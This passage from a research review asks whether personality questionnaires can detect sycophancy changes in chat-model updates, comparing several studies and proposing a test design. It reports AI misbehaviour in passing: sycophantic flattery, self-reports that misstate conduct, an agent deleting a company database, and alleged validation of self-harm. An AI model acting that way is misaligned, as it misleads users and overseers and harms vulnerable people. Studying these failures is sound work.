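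The ceiling on item scores matters more when coverage is also poor. Suppose flattery affects only the items about trust and finding fault, and both start at 4.5. Together they can raise the trait mean by only 0.11, and detecting that increase would take 37 runs per version.

Many users said GPT-5 was colder, but it had almost the same agreeableness score as GPT-4o in the one study that gave them the same inventory. A ceiling also can't explain this result, because agreeableness had plenty of room to fall.

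The ceiling comes partly from how researchers give the test. Showing items one at a time, as Salecha and colleagues did with GPT-4, lowers the score and leaves more room for a later version to score higher.

### When self-description and conduct come apart

Better items and more room on the scale would not help if a model's answers had little to do with its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the BFI and a self-control questionnaire to 12 post-trained models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each test 27 times per model, three times with each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

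The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. A card game measured risk-taking, a word-sorting test measured stereotyping, and factual questions with confidence ratings provided two measures of honesty. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave each model a yes-or-no moral dilemma, presented it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer, and counted how often the model changed its answer.

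Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people would predict, which is close to chance. Self-reported agreeableness had no significant link with sycophancy across all 12 models combined, but higher agreeableness scores went with more sycophancy in the six large models, as in people, and with less in the six small ones.

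Han and colleagues also instructed the models to be agreeable and checked which measures revealed the instruction. When self-reported agreeableness rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a model had received the instruction were multiplied by about 52, compared with only 1.03 for the same rise in sycophancy. At least one of the three wordings they tried had a significant effect on sycophancy, but the largest effect multiplied the odds by only about 1.4.

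This experiment resembles an update because it measures the same models with and without a change. The questionnaire would have given a false alarm, since the scores moved a great deal while the behaviour hardly changed. The experiment does not show that a questionnaire would miss a real change in behaviour, which is the concern with the April 2025 update. Its test of behaviour, whether a model switches sides on a moral dilemma, is also narrow, because a model could praise users lavishly without switching sides.

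Human personality traits may be a poor way to describe chat models. Contreras tested this with the items written for chat models, using statistical analysis to group 100 of these items into five scales. The 25 models also wrote 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary prompts. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies on the five qualities the scales measure, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
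|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, is cautious) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original, has opinions) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds unrequested detail) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The people and the model judges agreed fairly well, so the models really did differ, but the models' self-descriptions mostly failed to reflect those differences. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's self-description placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above average.

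Verbosity was the partial exception, though self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in the replies. The models' ranking on agree-or-disagree items was also unrelated to their ranking on items that asked them to choose a response to a scenario (a correlation of −0.07).

The result is least informative about sycophancy. Deference is the closest of the five scales to it, but every model scored near the bottom of that scale, and people's ratings of deference were among the least reliable. With only 25 models, the correlation for any one scale is also imprecise. The average correlation across the scales is more precise, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of BFI scores with agent behaviour had a similar result.

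A third study relies on weaker evidence about behaviour. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 between each of 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as cruel and kind. They compared the answers with public ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The commercial models mostly described themselves as heroic and kind. GPT-5's closest matches included the android Data from *Star Trek* and Janet, the all-knowing assistant in *The Good Place*.

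Prama and colleagues contrast these flattering portraits with known failures, including invented legal citations, an agent that deleted a company's database, and a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT validated a teenager's thoughts of self-harm. These cases come from courts, news reports and earlier research. The researchers did not measure how often any of the 22 models flattered or misled people, so they cannot show how inaccurate the models' self-descriptions were. A model could respond kindly in most conversations and still fail badly in a few.

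The study scored successive versions of GPT on an axis from demon to angel. GPT-4.1 scored 4.37 towards angel, GPT-5 4.22, GPT-5.1 3.42 and GPT-5.2 3.05. OpenAI had described GPT-5.1 as warmer than GPT-5, but its angel score was 19% lower. Its scores for being traditional and for being a geek also fell, by 21% and 25%. All three would fall if GPT-5.1 placed itself nearer the middle of each axis.

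Contreras and Prama et al. offer a similar explanation for the gap. Post-training teaches a model to describe itself as a good assistant, which may not match how it has learned to behave in other conversations. The April 2025 update fits this explanation. OpenAI based its new reward on users' reactions to ordinary replies, and users seldom ask ChatGPT to rate itself on 44 statements, so a questionnaire score could have stayed the same while the replies changed. But training can also change behavior well outside the situations where a reward applies, as it did with the goblin metaphors, so the flattery might have spread to questionnaire answers too.

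A model's self-report could be a poor guide to how it compares with other models and still change when the model does, so weak correlations between models do not prove that questionnaires fail to detect updates. If 25 people each used a different bathroom scale, and each scale was wrong by a different amount, the readings would rank the people badly, but each scale would still show whether its owner had gained weight.

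A model's questionnaire scores and its replies can change in opposite directions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, self-reported agreeableness fell while the replies became slightly warmer. One update isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Evidence that scores can predict behaviour

The main evidence on the other side comes from Serapio-García's team at the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) reports that the team tested 18 models and could reliably measure and shape their personalities. Contreras reports that the largest models' scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established benchmarks. Such high correlations show that personality tests agree with one another, but they don't show that the tests predict behaviour.

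In the team's test with social media posts, the posts changed along with the questionnaire scores, so the scores predicted something about the model's writing. Complaints about chat models are often about wording, so these posts may be a better guide to what users notice than a card game or a moral dilemma.

This does not show that a questionnaire would detect an update. An instruction to be extremely friendly can affect the questionnaire and the posts separately, because the model receives it in both cases. An update usually comes with no such description of the intended personality. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, one of the researchers also warned that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

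Scores may predict behaviour better in larger models. Han and colleagues calculated the share of each model's links between traits and tasks that ran in the direction expected from people. The share was 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model. Only the 82% figure was clearly above chance. If the pattern holds, questionnaires could be more useful for today's commercial models than the averages suggest.

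### Rating the replies instead

Asking people about a model's replies comes closer to what users complain about than giving the model a questionnaire. The Social Sycophancy Scale asks people about replies using eight items, each rated from 1 to 5. Rehani and colleagues started with 30 items and refined them in three studies with 877 people in total. The table shows the average ratings from the second study, in which 291 people each read one chat.

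| Part of the scale | What its items ask about | Sycophantic bot | Challenging bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's view, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | 4.46 | 2.70 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to win favour | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and the user | 3.93 | 3.51 |
| Whole scale | All eight items | 4.09 | 2.70 |

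The two bots differed by 2.3 standard deviations on the whole scale. In the third study, with new readers and different chats, they differed by 1.6. These are very large effects, but Rehani and colleagues had chosen bots with opposite instructions. An ordinary update would probably make a smaller difference. A study would need about 63 readers per version to detect a difference of half a standard deviation.

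Researchers should report the parts of the scale separately because people react to them differently. Readers trusted a bot less when they found it obsequious and more when they found it excited. If an update reduced flattery and increased enthusiasm, the total score might not change even though users noticed both changes.

Obsequiousness was also unrelated to how empathetic the bot seemed. This supports the idea that GPT-5 could flatter users less without scoring lower on empathy.

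Language models can also apply the scale. Three of them rated 838 chats and separated the bots even more sharply than people did. But they gave the sycophantic bot averages of 4.73 to 4.91, so a more sycophantic version could hardly have scored higher, while human ratings left more room. The paper also names different versions of the three models in its methods than in its discussion, which makes the automated ratings harder to repeat.

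The scale's main limitation is that the readers judged other people's chats. People may find flattery harder to recognise when it is about their own ideas. A single chat also gives readers little chance to notice repeated praise.

### A test before and after an update

A company could settle the question by saving snapshots from before and after an update, then testing both in three ways. Outside researchers could do the same with dated snapshots while both remained available. Both versions would need the same system prompt and settings.

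Researchers would first give each snapshot the BFI-44 and the 100 items Contreras developed. About 40 runs per version would be enough to detect small changes, and varying the wording of the instructions would show whether a difference depended on the prompt.

For the behavioural measure, both snapshots would answer the same few hundred everyday requests, plus some prompts with known faults, such as false claims or hopeless business plans. People should rate at least some of the replies without knowing which version wrote them. Relying on model judges alone could be misleading, because in the study by Contreras, their ratings of responsiveness agreed with the models' self-reports much more than people's ratings did.

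The third part would involve regular users who had agreed in advance that their model might change. All of them would use the old version for two weeks, and then researchers would secretly move half to the new one. Two weeks later, all the users would rate their recent chats on the Social Sycophancy Scale and say whether they thought the model had changed.

The users who stayed on the old version would show how often people imagine a change. If 40% of the switched group and 25% of the others reported a change, the update would account for the difference of 15 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 150 people in each group.

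The pattern of results would help separate the explanations.

| What changes after an update | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Replies, users' ratings and both inventories | Questionnaires detect what users notice |
| Replies, users' ratings and the items by Contreras, but not the BFI-44 | The BFI-44 does not cover the behaviour |
| Replies and users' ratings every time, but the inventories only when the model becomes colder | A ceiling hides increases in warmth |
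| Replies and users' ratings, but neither inventory in either direction | The model's self-description does not follow its conduct |
| The inventories only | The model answers questionnaires differently but treats users the same |

A single update could show that a questionnaire can miss a change, but finding out how often this happens would require many more, including updates that drew no complaints. If the true correlation between changes in scores and changes in users' ratings were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 updates to have an 80% chance of detecting it. OpenAI has announced tone changes roughly once every four weeks, and at that pace collecting 29 updates would take a little over two years.
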